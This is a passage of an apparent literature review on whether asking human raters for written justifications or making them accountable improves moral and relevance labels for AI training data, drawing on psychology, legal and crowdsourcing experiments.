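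This fits the idea that a second look helps only when people can recognise the error. A rater who reads that the medicine gives the patient an 80% chance of living has no reason to suspect she would have reacted differently to a 20% chance of dying. She can write a careful rationale and still be influenced by the wording. A developer could try to catch the error by showing her both versions and asking whether any difference between her scores is deliberate.

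### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Writing down reasons helps more when a quick check is enough to expose a mistake. Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol (2020), in *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training*, tested 1,748 people online with the Cognitive Reflection Test 2, a set of short puzzles. In one, you overtake the runner in second place and have to say what place you are in. "First" comes to mind quickly, but the answer is second.

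Isler and colleagues compared two control groups with groups that had to wait, recall a memory, justify their answers, take a brief course on avoiding common biases, or take the course and justify their answers. Justification and the course both improved performance, but the researchers found no evidence that waiting or recalling a memory did.

The study used an online form asking for reasons, which is close to what most raters see, and participants had no interviewer to prepare for. The waiting group makes the study more informative than a comparison with people who answer at once, because if justification had helped only by slowing people down, waiting should have helped too. It seems more likely that people who try to explain why "first" is correct discover that it isn't.

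The pharmacist's case includes puzzles of this kind, such as whether she or a colleague made the false entry. A rater who has to explain her judgment may catch a misreading. Choosing between a 3 and a 5 is different because no calculation can prove either rating wrong. Training raters on moral questions is also difficult because a course on "common errors" in judging the pharmacist could easily teach them the company's opinion of her.

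### Judges who dislike the defendant

Courts have required written reasons for much longer than AI companies have. *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* describes two hopes behind the practice, that writing encourages judges to deliberate and that it makes them more accountable. These effects are hard to separate in real cases because the parties and higher courts can read what a judge writes.

Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, ran experiments with serving Chinese judges. Some judges received information designed to give them negative feelings about a defendant. The information influenced judges who had to write down their reasons before deciding significantly less than it influenced judges who went straight to a decision. As professionals judging blame, they are a closer match for moral raters than students tasting jam are.

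The judges who went straight to a decision had less time, so Liu ran a second experiment and found that a compulsory period of deliberation reduced bias much as writing did. This suggests that writing helped mostly by giving judges time to think, rather than by making them put reasons into words. The benefit therefore didn't depend on having a reader, although judges may picture an appeal court out of habit whenever they write.

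Waiting helped Liu's judges but not the people solving Isler's puzzles. This may be because dislike of a defendant fades after a few minutes, while a wrong answer to a puzzle remains just as convincing. The judges may also have used the time to go over the case, whereas people filling in an online form may have looked at something else. A pause might do as much as a text box if a developer is mainly worried about anger or disgust, but a text box is probably better for preventing careless reading.

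In his third experiment, Liu had judges leave the writing to someone else, as some judges do with their clerks. This strengthened their biases. A rater who picks a score and has a chatbot write the rationale does something similar. The dataset would contain a fluent explanation, but the rater would have missed the chance to reconsider, and the explanation might reassure her that her first reaction was right.

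Judges can also write good reasons for a biased decision. In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) again found that legally irrelevant facts could influence Chinese judges, and that the judges could use a range of legal techniques to justify the result. So requiring written reasons may reduce a bias without removing it, and the remaining bias may be hard to see in the text.

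### What kind of task is a moral label?

Rating the pharmacist is partly like solving a puzzle, where written reasons should help, and partly like tasting jam, where they may do harm. Raters have to keep track of who knew what and treat similar cases alike, and explicit reasoning is useful for both. They also have to weigh a frightened patient against a dishonest record, which many people can do more confidently than they can explain.

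The comparison with jam is imperfect because nobody owes an explanation for preferring one jam to another, whereas someone who calls the pharmacist's act extremely wrong is blaming her, and she could fairly ask why. One view is therefore that a moral score that changes when the rater looks for reasons was never well founded. The opposite view is that a good moral judge, like a good taster, may respond to something real before finding the words for it. The jam experiment can't settle this, because no panel of experts has a ranking of wrongful acts that everyone accepts.

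One influential theory in psychology holds that people have quick moral intuitions, which slower deliberation can then correct. *Reasoning supports forgiving accidental harms* notes that other researchers have questioned this sequence, and that some experiments designed to make people more or less reflective had no effect on their moral judgments.

How a developer presents the cases may also matter. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* reports that people who rated treatments one at a time relied mainly on features that were easy to assess. People gave more weight to quantities, such as how much good a treatment would do, when they saw the treatments side by side or had to supply the number that would make two treatments equally ethical. Those who tended to think analytically were less likely to contradict themselves between formats.

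Most raters score one story at a time, a format that encourages shortcuts. Adding a text box may not prevent them, because the most noticeable feature of a story is often also the easiest to write about. If a rater compared the pharmacist with a colleague who hid ten times as much medicine, for ten patients, she would have to decide whether the amount matters, even without writing a justification.

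## What does accountability do to moral judgments?

Only a few experiments have asked people to justify moral judgments to someone else. These experiments are closer to moral labelling than studies of jam or grade averages, but their results are harder to interpret because a change in a moral score can mean two things.

Suppose raters who must justify their ratings stop judging the pharmacist more harshly for being curt. If they already believed her manner was irrelevant, accountability has removed an influence they would reject. But suppose they also become stricter about false records, and her average score rises from 4 to 5. They have then moved away from utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that does the most good overall, and towards theories on which some acts are wrong even when they do more good than harm. A utilitarian would call that a change for the worse, and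 the experiment can't show that the utilitarian is mistaken.

### Liking someone

People tend to judge those they like as more moral. In one field experiment, a librarian arbitrarily waived some students' fines for overdue books. Although this broke the rules, these students judged her decision more moral than the students who had to pay did, because they liked her more.

A later laboratory experiment tested whether accountability weakens this bias. The 376 participants, mostly from a Polish university's volunteer pool, thought they were in a live video chat with a woman who was guessing which emotions they were acting out, but she was a recording. She copied each expression for half of them, for example by smiling back, and kept her face still for the others. Participants liked her much more when she copied them (5.34 versus 3.57 on a 7-point scale).

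Before any of this, half of the participants were told they would have a recorded interview afterwards, as in Tetlock and Boettger's study of dilution. The other half were told their answers were anonymous and confidential. Everyone then estimated how likely the woman was to do each of eight unethical things, such as pirating software or breaking company policy. The table shows the results on a scale from 0 to 6, where higher scores mean a better opinion of her character.

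| | She copied them | She kept still | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not accountable | 3.34 | 2.62 | 0.72 |
| Accountable | 3.07 | 2.85 | 0.22 |

The difference was 0.62 standard deviations without accountability and 0.22 with it. The second figure was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that accountability had eliminated the bias. It would be safer to say "reduced", because the remaining difference could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to 0.53. The researchers also estimated how much of the effect came from liking the woman rather than from some other consequence of being copied, and that part was still about 60% as large among accountable participants as among the rest.

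Still, this is the clearest example of accountability weakening an influence that people would disown, since few would claim that a stranger is less likely to pirate software because she smiled back. Accountability made the judgments more consistent without making them kinder or harsher overall. The average across the two versions of the woman was 2.98 for participants who weren't accountable and 2.96 for those who were.

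The participants were guessing what the woman might do, whereas a rater already knows what the pharmacist did, so liking may have less influence on the rater's score. It could still affect how the rater judges details the story leaves open, such as whether the pharmacist meant to repay the money.

A warning might achieve much of the same effect more cheaply. In a companion experiment, 792 people in Britain read the political opinions of someone who seemed to agree or disagree with them on most issues. They rated the person's character 0.83 points higher when the person seemed to agree with them. The difference fell to 0.37 among participants who had read that people often mistake likeable people for moral ones and were asked to set their feelings aside. A developer could add a similar two-sentence warning to the guidelines without hiring anyone to read justifications. The experiments don't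 show which method works better, because they used different ways of making people like someone.

### Anger from an earlier story

In *Sober Second Thought*, Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock (1998) tested whether accountability stops people from taking out their anger on the wrong person. Participants watched either a video that made them angry or a neutral one. In what seemed to be a separate study, they then read fictional civil cases about defendants who had caused harm, and decided how responsible they were and what punishment they deserved.

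Participants who had seen the anger-inducing video considered fewer of the facts in each case. The angrier they said they were, the more they blamed and punished defendants who had nothing to do with the video. Accountability weakened this link and led people to judge in a more complex way. The results held across four cases that differed in story, severity of harm and how far the defendant had intended it.

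An account quoted in Sunwords' *Angry at work?* adds that the video showed a boy being bullied, and that accountable participants expected to explain their decisions to an expert whose views they didn't know. They were as angry as the other participants but judged the defendants less harshly. Accountability reduced the effect of their anger on their verdicts without reducing the anger itself, much as accountable participants in the liking experiment still liked the woman who had copied them.

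The effect of anger on later judgments may also depend on whether the criminal in the first story is punished. In a follow-up experiment, participants were about equally angry about a serious crime either way, but their anger affected their judgments of unrelated cases only when the criminal went unpunished.

This could easily happen in a labelling project, because raters read one story after another. Someone who has just read about a landlord who cheats a widow and gets away with it might give the pharmacist a 6 instead of a 4. Showing each rater the stories in a different order would keep the pharmacist's story from always following the landlord's, but some raters would still judge her while angry at him. If the 1998 result carries over, expecting to justify their scores to a reviewer whose views they don't know would help these raters keep that anger from affecting her score.

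The 1998 experiment concerned only anger with an unrelated cause. A rater may also be angry at the pharmacist herself for deceiving an employer who trusted her, and may consider that anger a fitting response to what she did. If accountability reduced the influence of that anger too, the developer couldn't assume that the labels had improved.

### When a dubious decision turns out well

People often judge a questionable decision more leniently if it has good results. Silva and Simões (2011), in *The Impact of Accountability on Judgments of Ethical Decisions*, tested how accountability affects this tendency in 251 participants. Some were accountable to unknown third parties for how they reached their judgments, some were accountable for the outcome of their judgments, and some were not accountable.

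When the decision had good or neutral consequences, participants who were accountable for their process judged the decision more severely than the other two groups did. When the consequences were bad, accountability made no difference, because people found the decision unacceptable anyway. How much participants enjoyed hard thinking did not affect these results.

One interpretation is that people who must explain how they judged rely less on results and more on the decision itself. But accountability may just have made people harsher. Suppose raters who aren't accountable give the pharmacist a 3 if the patient recovers, a 4 if his condition stays the same and a 6.5 if he dies. Accountable raters might give her a 4, a 5 and a 6.5. They may have given less weight to the outcome, or they may have wanted to add a point in every case but had almost no room at the top of the scale. A researcher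 could separate these explanations by using a milder wrong that scored well below the maximum of 7 even with the worst outcome. General harshness would then raise all three scores.

Even if accountable people give less weight to consequences, that isn't always an improvement. Most people would probably reject some of luck's influence on their judgments. If the patient recovers because his illness was milder than anyone knew, that doesn't make the pharmacist's decision any wiser. But if he recovers because of the medicine, that is the result she wanted, and a utilitarian would say that its likelihood is the main thing to consider. A justification requirement that made raters ignore both kinds of recovery would correct an error, but it would also introduce a moral theory that gives less weight to consequences.

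The developer could separately vary what the pharmacist had reason to expect and whether the patient recovered. She would have good reason to expect the medicine to work in some versions of the story and little reason in others, and the patient would recover in half of the versions of each kind. If accountable raters gave less weight to whether he happened to recover but the same weight to what she had reason to expect, the change in their judgments would be easier to defend.

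### Reasons without an audience

Four online experiments with about 3,600 participants tested how reasons affect moral judgments when nobody will ask about them. They used two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In the switch version, pulling a lever sends the trolley onto another track, where it kills one person. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Most people accept pulling the lever and reject pushing the man.

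In the first two experiments, participants read eight ready-made arguments and ticked those they were considering. Some saw only arguments against the usual answer to their version, some saw only arguments for it, and some saw four of each. A control group saw none. Everyone then rated how permissible the sacrifice was, from 1 to 7. The participants did not write any arguments themselves.

Arguments for the usual answer changed nothing, perhaps because people had already thought of them. Arguments against it made people less willing to pull the lever, by at least a third of a standard deviation in both experiments. A mixed list had about the same effect, although people ticked more of its arguments for the usual answer than against it (2.1 versus 1.6 in the first experiment).

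Judgments about pushing the man hardly changed. In the second experiment only, the list of opposing arguments made people reliably more willing to accept pushing him. The mixed list never had this effect. The researchers suggest that people are less open to opposing arguments when their first reaction is strong.

The third and fourth experiments separated the effect of reasons from the effect of time. Some participants waited two minutes before judging, without reading any arguments. Others read opposing arguments and judged immediately, read them and then waited, or waited and then read them. Waiting alone had no detectable effect on either version. In the switch version, all three groups that read arguments became less willing to pull the lever, and those who waited after reading changed most. In the fourth experiment, the group that waited after reading averaged 3.73, compared with 4.34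 for people who judged right after reading and 4.27 for people who waited first. A delay therefore seems to change judgments only if people have something new to think about.

A pause alone helped Liu's judges, but Liu had given them a reason to dislike the defendant. Nobody had stirred up the trolley participants' feelings about the person on the track. If a rater simply thinks that the patient's need outweighs a false record, waiting two minutes probably won't change her score.

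The opposing arguments made people less utilitarian on the switch version and, when they had any effect, more utilitarian on the footbridge version. The direction depended on which arguments the researchers put on the list. The researchers describe the shift away from the usual answer as a move towards more objective judgment, but their evidence doesn't establish that. If a developer showed raters eight reasons why falsifying accounts is wrong, the pharmacist's average would probably rise, and eight reasons for helping a patient in need would probably lower it, but neither change would show that the raters had become better judges.

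The mixed list provides better evidence of improvement. People who saw arguments on both sides still changed their judgments, which suggests they had overlooked something they considered relevant once they read it. A rater who has thought only about the patient might likewise change her score if prompted to also consider the owner, and she might be glad of the prompt. But participants may also have taken the arguments as a hint that the researchers expected them to reconsider.

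A text box requires less than these lists did. A rater who fills it with the first reasons that come to mind will mostly write down what she already thinks, which is close to reading arguments for the usual answer. Asking her for the best objection to her score might work better, although the experiments didn't test objections that people had to come up with themselves.

### Loyalty to one's own side

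The accountable participants in the liking and anger experiments answered to outsiders. People may respond differently when they answer to members of their own group, even if nobody tells them what the group wants.

Wildschut, van Horen and Hart (2015), in *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*, tested this with 236 female students in England who played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or compete. Each player earns more by competing, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both compete than if they both cooperate. Some students played for themselves. Others played in teams of three that would share their earnings, each against a member of the other team. Half the students expected to discuss their choice afterwards with the two students seated on their side of the laboratory, and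 half expected their choice to stay anonymous.

Among students who played for a team, 50% competed if they expected the discussion and 26% if they didn't. Among those who played for themselves, the figures were 14% and 17%. Accountability made people more selfish when they played for a group but not when they played for themselves. The evidence that it affected the two kinds of player differently is thin. The p-value was 0.041 in the main analysis and 0.085 in an alternative one, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Earlier experiments also found that team members who must answer to their team compete more.

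Accountability didn't noticeably change what team players thought their teammates wanted: about half in each condition thought their teammates wanted them to compete. But that belief predicted what players did much better when they expected to face their teammates. As with Brown's advertising staff, keeping the audience's views secret may therefore not prevent the effect.

Choosing in a game differs from judging someone else's conduct, so these results are only weak evidence about labelling. If the developer hires pharmacists as raters and has other pharmacists read their reasons, the raters might go easy on a colleague who helped a patient, or judge her harshly to show that the profession doesn't tolerate false records. Either way, they would give the answer they think pharmacists owe each other. Some would disown that influence, while others would say that loyalty to colleagues, or to the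 standards of the profession, is a moral reason like any other.

Changing who raters must answer to may help. Wildschut and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment in which people competed less if they expected to meet the other players. By analogy, a pharmacist who had to explain her score to a pharmacy owner and a patient might find it harder to rely on her colleagues' sympathy.

Accountable people may also choose the answer that makes them look good. A rater might worry that giving the pharmacist a 1 would seem careless about honesty, or that giving her a 7 would seem heartless. The participants in the trolley experiments had no audience to impress, so those experiments didn't measure how strong such worries are. A developer could test for these worries by having some raters score the story under their own names and others anonymously, with both groups writing reasons.

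### Seeing what other people think

Participants in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) saw other people's opinions but did not have to justify themselves to anyone. The experiment therefore tests the effect of knowing others' opinions without accountability. The 1989 study of audiences could not isolate that effect.

The stories came from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Chen and colleagues chose 135 of them and counted 54,827 verdicts by forum users. They then asked 2,159 participants whether the writer was at fault in each of two stories, and how confident they were. Next, participants saw how many users agreed and disagreed with them, how many on each side sounded certain, or both. A control group did an unrelated task instead. Everyone then judged the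 story again.

Chen and colleagues counted a judgment as weakened if the participant changed the verdict or became less confident in it. This happened to 5.3% of judgments in the control group, 15.9% when participants saw how opinion was divided, and 10.6% when they saw only how certain each side was. Among participants who saw only the division of opinion, 27.3% of judgments weakened when most users disagreed with the participant, compared with 7.9% when most agreed. The display contained no arguments or new facts about the story.

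Seeing other opinions also made many people more confident. When participants saw how opinion was divided, they became more confident without changing their verdict in 25.9% of the judgments that were not already at full confidence, compared with 8.6% in the control group. A labelling platform that told raters how their colleagues had scored the pharmacist could therefore make the majority more confident and the minority less so, even if nobody learned anything new about the case.

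When participants in the minority saw both kinds of information, 18.1% of their judgments weakened if their own side was at least as certain as the majority, and 20.3% if it was less certain. That difference could easily be chance, so it offers little support for Chen and colleagues' suggestion that confident allies may help a minority to resist pressure. Confident allies made a clearer difference to people in the majority (4.0% against 11.7%).

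Participants could explain why they had changed or kept their answer, and the researchers analysed 2,744 of these explanations. Among the explanations from people who saw only how opinion was divided, about a third mentioned the division. One person whose judgment weakened wrote that the nearly even split left them uncertain. Another, who didn't change, wrote, "I'm not swayed by other people's opinions." People who dismissed the information almost always kept their judgment. But the explanations were optional and came after the final answer, so they can't show whether other people's opinions caused the changes or how writing an explanation affected judgments.

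Changing one's mind after learning that others disagree is not always a mistake. If 80 out of 100 people think the pharmacist did something seriously wrong, a rater might reasonably wonder what she has missed, and she might not object to having been influenced. Chen and colleagues caution that the revised judgments were not necessarily better. However, five raters who have seen each other's scores also give the developer less information than five who judged separately, because some of their agreement is copied. Requiring justifications is likely to add to this problem if the reviewer's comments reveal what the majority thinks.

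### Telling a corrected bias from a changed view

A developer can measure the two kinds of change separately. In the invented figures used earlier, raters gave the warm pharmacist 3.8 and the curt one 4.9. Suppose accountable raters give them 5.1 and 5.4. The gap due to manner falls from 1.1 points to 0.3, which is an improvement if raters consider manner irrelevant. But the average score rises from 4.35 to 5.25. The developer would need a separate argument to call that rise an improvement, and might have to correct for it before mixing these labels with older ones.

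Someone also has to decide which details are irrelevant. Raters who expect an interview might say that the pharmacist's warmth doesn't matter because that is the respectable answer. It would be better to ask a separate group in private, as Tetlock and Boettger did when they chose their useless facts about Robert. People will probably disagree about whether outcomes or loyalty to colleagues matter. In that case, the developer could ask each rater for her own view in private, some weeks before the labelling, and check whether accountability brings her scores closer to it. If accountability makes raters ignore outcomes even though they think outcomes matter, it has changed their moral judgments instead of helping them apply their own standards.

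People also change their moral views for good reasons, so a rater who is persuaded by a new argument hasn't necessarily given in to anyone. In a 2012 experiment, Paxton and colleagues gave people either a strong or a weak argument defending incest between a brother and sister. People who had two minutes to reflect were more accepting of the couple's behaviour after the strong argument than after the weak one, but those who judged immediately reacted to both in much the same way. A developer could do something similar with the pharmacist case by giving accountable and unaccountable raters either a good or a poor argument for leniency. If accountable raters moved only for the good argument, they would at least be responding to its quality, whereas if they moved equally for both, they would probably be trying to please whoever supplied the argument.

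## Do required rationales make crowd workers' labels more accurate?

Some labelling tasks, unlike the pharmacist's case, have answers that researchers can check, so they offer the most direct test of whether asking for reasons makes raters more careful. Most of the evidence comes from crowd workers, who do short online tasks for a few cents each, usually for people they will never meet.

### Copying a passage from a web page

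*Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), by McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, reported a large comparison on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people sign up for labeling tasks. Workers read a search request, such as one for information on adopting a dog, and judged on a four-point scale how relevant a web page was to it. The researchers compared the answers with gold labels from assessors at NIST, the American standards institute.

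In the plain design, workers gave only a label. In the passage design, they also had to copy two or three sentences from the page that supported the label. In the review design, one worker gave a label and a passage, and four others saw both and confirmed or changed the label. Each design produced five judgments on each of 700 pages, or 10,500 judgments in all. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) analyses the same experiment in more detail, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

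The table shows how often the labels matched NIST's. Where there are five judgments, the figures come from a majority vote.

| Judgments per page | Relevant or not | Three levels of relevance |
|---|---|---|
| One plain label | 65% | 47% |
| One label with a passage | 80% | 64% |
| One label with a passage, one reviewer | 85% | 75% |
| Five plain labels | 84% | 74% |
| Five labels with passages | 92% | 84% |
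| Five labels with passages, filtered | 96% | 91% |
| One label with a passage, four reviewers | 96% | 93% |

A single label without a supporting passage was not very useful. NIST had marked 54% of the pages as relevant, so a worker who called every page relevant would have been 54% accurate. Asking workers for a passage as well raised accuracy to 80%, even though the researchers calculated that figure from the labels alone.

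The 65% is hard to reconcile with the result for five plain labels. If five workers are each right 65% of the time and err independently, the majority should be right about 76% of the time, not 84%. Shared mistakes would normally push that figure below 76%. The comparison between groups of five, 84% against 92%, may therefore be a more reliable measure of the benefit than the 15-point gain for single labels.

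### Why passages help when nobody uses them

A worker who must copy a passage to support her label has to look for one, and may notice something that changes her mind. The requirement also weakens the incentive to click carelessly. A worker paid five cents a page earns most by clicking at once, but if she must also find a passage that fits a random answer, she saves little or no time by not reading the page properly. Workers may also worry about getting caught, because a requester can easily check a copied passage.

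Only the last of these explanations involves accountability. Kutlu and colleagues say they tested their explanations indirectly, by comparing the labels' accuracy, and did not ask workers what they were thinking. Giving half of the workers the self-deleting text box suggested earlier would show whether expecting a check mattered.

Requiring raters to copy a passage would give less protection against careless moral labels than against careless labels of web pages. Finding a suitable passage in a long web page takes some reading, but the pharmacist's story is only a few sentences. A rater could copy "hides the loss in the pharmacy's accounts" in seconds and attach it to any score from 2 to 7.

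Some labels are also harder to support with a passage. A worker can copy one sentence to show that a page is relevant, but can't show that a whole page is irrelevant this way, and some workers who chose "not relevant" just wrote "N/A". The researchers considered asking for passages only with "relevant" labels, but feared that workers would then choose "not relevant" to save effort. A rater who thinks the pharmacist did nothing wrong has a similar problem. She could copy the part about the false record to support a harsh score, but no sentence in the story says that the record was harmless. If she is in a hurry, she may give a harsher score because it is easier to support.

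### Did the careless workers leave?

Mechanical Turk workers choose their own tasks, and the task paid the same whether or not it required copying a passage. Workers who wanted quick money may have seen the requirement and chosen other tasks. The labels from those who stayed would then be better even if the requirement had made nobody more careful.

Suppose half of the plain labels came from careful workers, who were right 80% of the time, and half from people clicking at random, who were right 50% of the time. The average would be

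$$0.5 \times 80\% + 0.5 \times 50\% = 65\%$$

If all the random clickers left, accuracy would rise to 80%, which is exactly the reported gain.

This extreme version is unlikely, because workers in the plain design agreed with one another too often. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among more than two raters, was 0.61. If half of the labels were random, it could not have been much higher than 0.25, even if the careful workers had always agreed. However, careless workers who all clicked the same button would agree more often than those who clicked at random. Part of the gain could also still be explained by a smaller number of careless workers leaving.

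Kutlu and colleagues checked whether the passage design had attracted more experienced workers, defined as those who completed at least 20 tasks. Experienced workers supplied a slightly larger share of the labels with passages (78%) than of the plain labels (75%). With passages, accuracy rose from 63% to 78.5% among experienced workers and from 61.5% to 74.7% among the others. But the researchers had lost data and had only 43% of the judgments for this check. These were not typical of the full experiment, in which experienced workers had supplied about half of the judgments.

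The check on workers' experience does not show how careful they were, and it leaves out people who saw the task and left. The researchers acknowledge that equal pay may have led some workers to avoid the passage design, abandon it or rush through it, and they leave the question to future research. Their data cannot rule out that dropout caused some of the improvement.

A better test would start all workers on labels alone, then randomly choose half to supply passages as well, with extra pay for the extra time. The researchers could record who quit in each group and compare the same workers' accuracy before and after the change.

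A developer who only wants accurate labels might not care whether workers improved or the worst ones left. The distinction matters more for moral labels, because the people who leave may not all be careless. Some may write slowly or be working in a second language, and the dataset would lose their moral views.

### How much time it takes

Experienced workers averaged 29 seconds per page when they had to copy a passage, about 7% longer than the 27 seconds they averaged when they didn't. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that both designs require much the same thinking, and that copying a passage just makes it visible.

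Only about 33 of the roughly 415 workers in each design (8%) were experienced, meaning they had reached 20 tasks, but they produced half the labels. Everyone was slow at first, but times fell faster for plain labels than for labels with passages, so passages added more time for beginners. The papers show this as a curve and give no average for beginners. Workers who stay for 20 tasks may also be those who find copying passages easy.

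Other forms of rationale may take longer. A 2007 study by Zaidan and colleagues introduced rationales in which annotators mark the words and phrases that support each label. One of the researchers and two students labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and marking the supporting text roughly doubled their time. They marked several phrases per review, whereas the Mechanical Turk workers could stop at one suitable passage.

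### Filtering labels by overlap

McDonnell and colleagues suspected that workers in a hurry would copy the first good evidence they found, and that accurate workers would therefore often copy the same sentences. So they tried removing labels when the copied passage didn't match any other worker's.

Suppose five workers copy passages from the same page. A program scores how much of the text matches in each pair of passages, from 0 to 1. If the closest pair scores 0.87, the program rounds this down to 0.8 and keeps every label whose passage scores at least 0.8 with another passage. It discards the label of a worker whose best match is 0.3. In the 2016 experiment, this filter raised the accuracy of five labels from 92% to 96%.

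A larger study did not reproduce the result. *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018) collected about 25,000 judgments on 5,000 pages, all with passages. The majority vote matched NIST 80% of the time, compared with 92% in the earlier experiment, and filtering reduced this to 78%. When labels were combined by a method that gives more weight to workers who seem reliable, filtering reduced accuracy from 80% to 75%. The researchers had changed several things since the earlier experiment, including how they chose the pages, so it is unclear why accuracy fell. No group gave labels without passages, so the study cannot show whether passages still helped.

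Errors in NIST's labels may explain part of the gap. Two of the researchers examined 200 pages on which the workers' majority disagreed with NIST's gold label. They agreed with NIST on just over half, and attributed 21.5% to NIST errors and 20% to matters of opinion.

In the same study, Kutlu and colleagues found that task order made a large difference. On a sample of 370 pages, the workers' majority label was right 78.1% of the time when they finished one search topic before starting another, and 67.3% when the topics were mixed. Changing the order costs almost nothing, so a developer should probably try it before paying for rationales. But grouping similar moral stories could also help raters work out what the reviewer wants.

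Filtering by overlap would be a poor way to clean moral labels, because it can remove a rater who noticed something the others missed. If four raters copy the sentence about the pharmacy's accounts and one copies the sentence about the patient, the program removes the fifth rater.

Similar reasons also don't always lead to the same label. *In the Eye of the Beholder* gives an example in which a rater judged a statement against a text and then against a picture. Both explanations depended on whether anything showed that the scene was in Colorado, but the rater chose "neutral" in one case and "contradiction" in the other. In another example, a rater chose "contradiction" both times for different reasons.

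### Asking a second worker to check

In the review design, workers read that "Alice" had searched for something and that "Tom" had judged a page and copied a passage to support his judgment. They decided whether Tom was right and explained why. One judge and one reviewer together were about as accurate as five workers giving plain labels (85% versus 84%).

Kutlu and colleagues also report that review corrected 82% of the initial errors and introduced no new ones. After these corrections, 96% of the labels were right, which matches the figure for four reviewers rather than one. The 82% probably describes the reviewers' combined vote, so a single reviewer would probably do worse.

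Some of the corrections were simple. One judge marked a page "definitely not relevant" to the search for a dog but copied a passage about dogs that needed homes, so the reviewer realised that the judge had probably clicked the wrong button. A reviewer could catch a similar slip if a rater gave the pharmacist a 6 but wrote that she had done almost nothing wrong.

Another reviewer lowered a label from "definitely" to "probably" relevant because the dog rescue organisation was in Australia and she suspected that Alice was in the United States. Alice's request did not say where she lived. The change happened to match the reference answer. But a reviewer who makes such assumptions about the pharmacist could replace one moral opinion with another while appearing to correct an error.

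The four reviewers had all read the same label and passage, so their opinions weren't independent. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that explanations written by language models can sway people's ratings of how plausible an answer is. The paper did not test this review design, but its result is a reason to have at least one reviewer score the item before seeing anyone else's reasons.

### Reasons in the workers' own words

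Experiments with free text are closer to what moral raters do. In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked workers whether a sentence showed that someone had lived in a particular place. The rules were not always intuitive. Working in a city didn't count as living there, but workers could assume that a national leader had lived in the country they led.

One group of 51 workers only answered the questions. A second group, of 116, answered, justified each answer, and then read an argument for the opposite answer and could change their minds. Before reading the opposing arguments, the second group was right 66% of the time, compared with 59% for the first. After reconsidering, they were right 71% of the time.

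Workers wrote each justification after choosing an answer, so writing it can't have improved that answer. They may have chosen more carefully because they knew they would have to justify their choice, or learned something from explaining earlier answers. The bonuses they could earn for good arguments and for being right after reconsidering may also have made them more careful. Dropout rates did not differ significantly, but Drapeau and colleagues say they can't rule out differences in who stayed.

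Kutlu and colleagues describe a 2017 image-labelling study by Chang and colleagues (not the forecasting researchers) in which asking for free-text justifications did not by itself improve accuracy. Kutlu and colleagues suggest that copied passages may work better because a requester can check them more easily, but no experiment described here compares the two on the same task.

Exchanging reasons can help more than just writing them, if workers can tell good arguments from bad ones. In an early version of MicroTalk, almost as many workers switched from a right answer to a wrong one as from a wrong answer to a right one. Drapeau and colleagues then looked separately at workers whose justifications scored as highly complex on a readability formula based on word and sentence length. These workers were right 63% of the time at first and 78% after reconsidering. Selecting moral raters this way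 would favour people with a certain education and writing style, whatever the quality of their moral judgment.

In *Cicero* (2018), workers argued back and forth instead of reading one fixed reply. This raised individual accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8% in a task based on the word game Codenames. However, the gain came from live debate, which is much harder to organise than asking for a rationale in a text box.

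### More raters or more reasons?

A developer could spend the same money on additional plain labels. Suppose that a plain label is right 70% of the time, a justified one is right 80% of the time, and raters make their mistakes independently. The chance that at least three of five plain raters are right is

$$0.7^5 + 5(0.7^4)(0.3) + 10(0.7^3)(0.3^2) \approx 83.7\%$$

and the chance that at least two of three justified raters are right is

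$$0.8^3 + 3(0.8^2)(0.2) = 89.6\%$$

Three justified labels are therefore more accurate than five plain ones, and they are also cheaper if each costs less than $5/3$, or about 1.67, times as much as a plain label. Judging by the experienced workers' times, a justified label would cost only 1.07 times as much. If it cost twice as much, because it took twice as long as in the film review study, three justified labels would cost the same as six plain ones. They could still be worth buying, because even seven plain raters would reach only 87.4% accuracy.

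The web page experiment produced similar figures. Three labels with passages were nearly 90% accurate, while five plain labels reached 84% by majority vote.

The calculation depends on the raters making different mistakes. Suppose instead that 70% of the items are so clear that everyone labels them correctly, and the other 30% mislead everyone in the same way. Each rater is still 70% accurate, but so is a majority vote among any number of them. If justifying their answers helps raters label a third of the misleading items correctly, one justified label is 80% accurate, and paying for two more would not improve accuracy.

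Drapeau and colleagues found something close to this with deliberately chosen difficult sentences, on which most workers often made the same mistake. Once each sentence had three or four answers without reasons, more answers hardly helped, and accuracy never rose above 65%. With the same budget, the full procedure, in which selected workers gave reasons and read opposing ones, reached 84%. These figures contradict Kutlu and colleagues, who describe the study as showing that extra labels were the better use of a fixed budget.

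Workers can correct a shared mistake about the rules if one of them notices the relevant rule and explains it. A shared moral bias, such as marking the pharmacist down for being curt, may be harder to correct. Adding raters with the same bias only makes the developer more confident in the biased average, and their rationales may make that average look better supported.

### Offensive posts and other contested labels

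Schaekermann et al. (2018) point out that earlier research on exchanging justifications focused on correct answers and assumed that workers could resolve every disagreement. Offensive speech is a harder test because workers may still honestly disagree after exchanging justifications, as in the pharmacist's case.

Recent datasets collect rationales for such posts, but collecting them doesn't test how they affect the labels. For *X-MuTeST* (2026), three raters marked the hateful words in each Hindi, Telugu or English post. Agreement was moderate to substantial at first, and it rose after the raters attended more guidance sessions and labelled the posts again. All three marked words throughout, so the improvement can't be credited to the rationales. The raters may have become more perceptive or learned which answers the researchers preferred.

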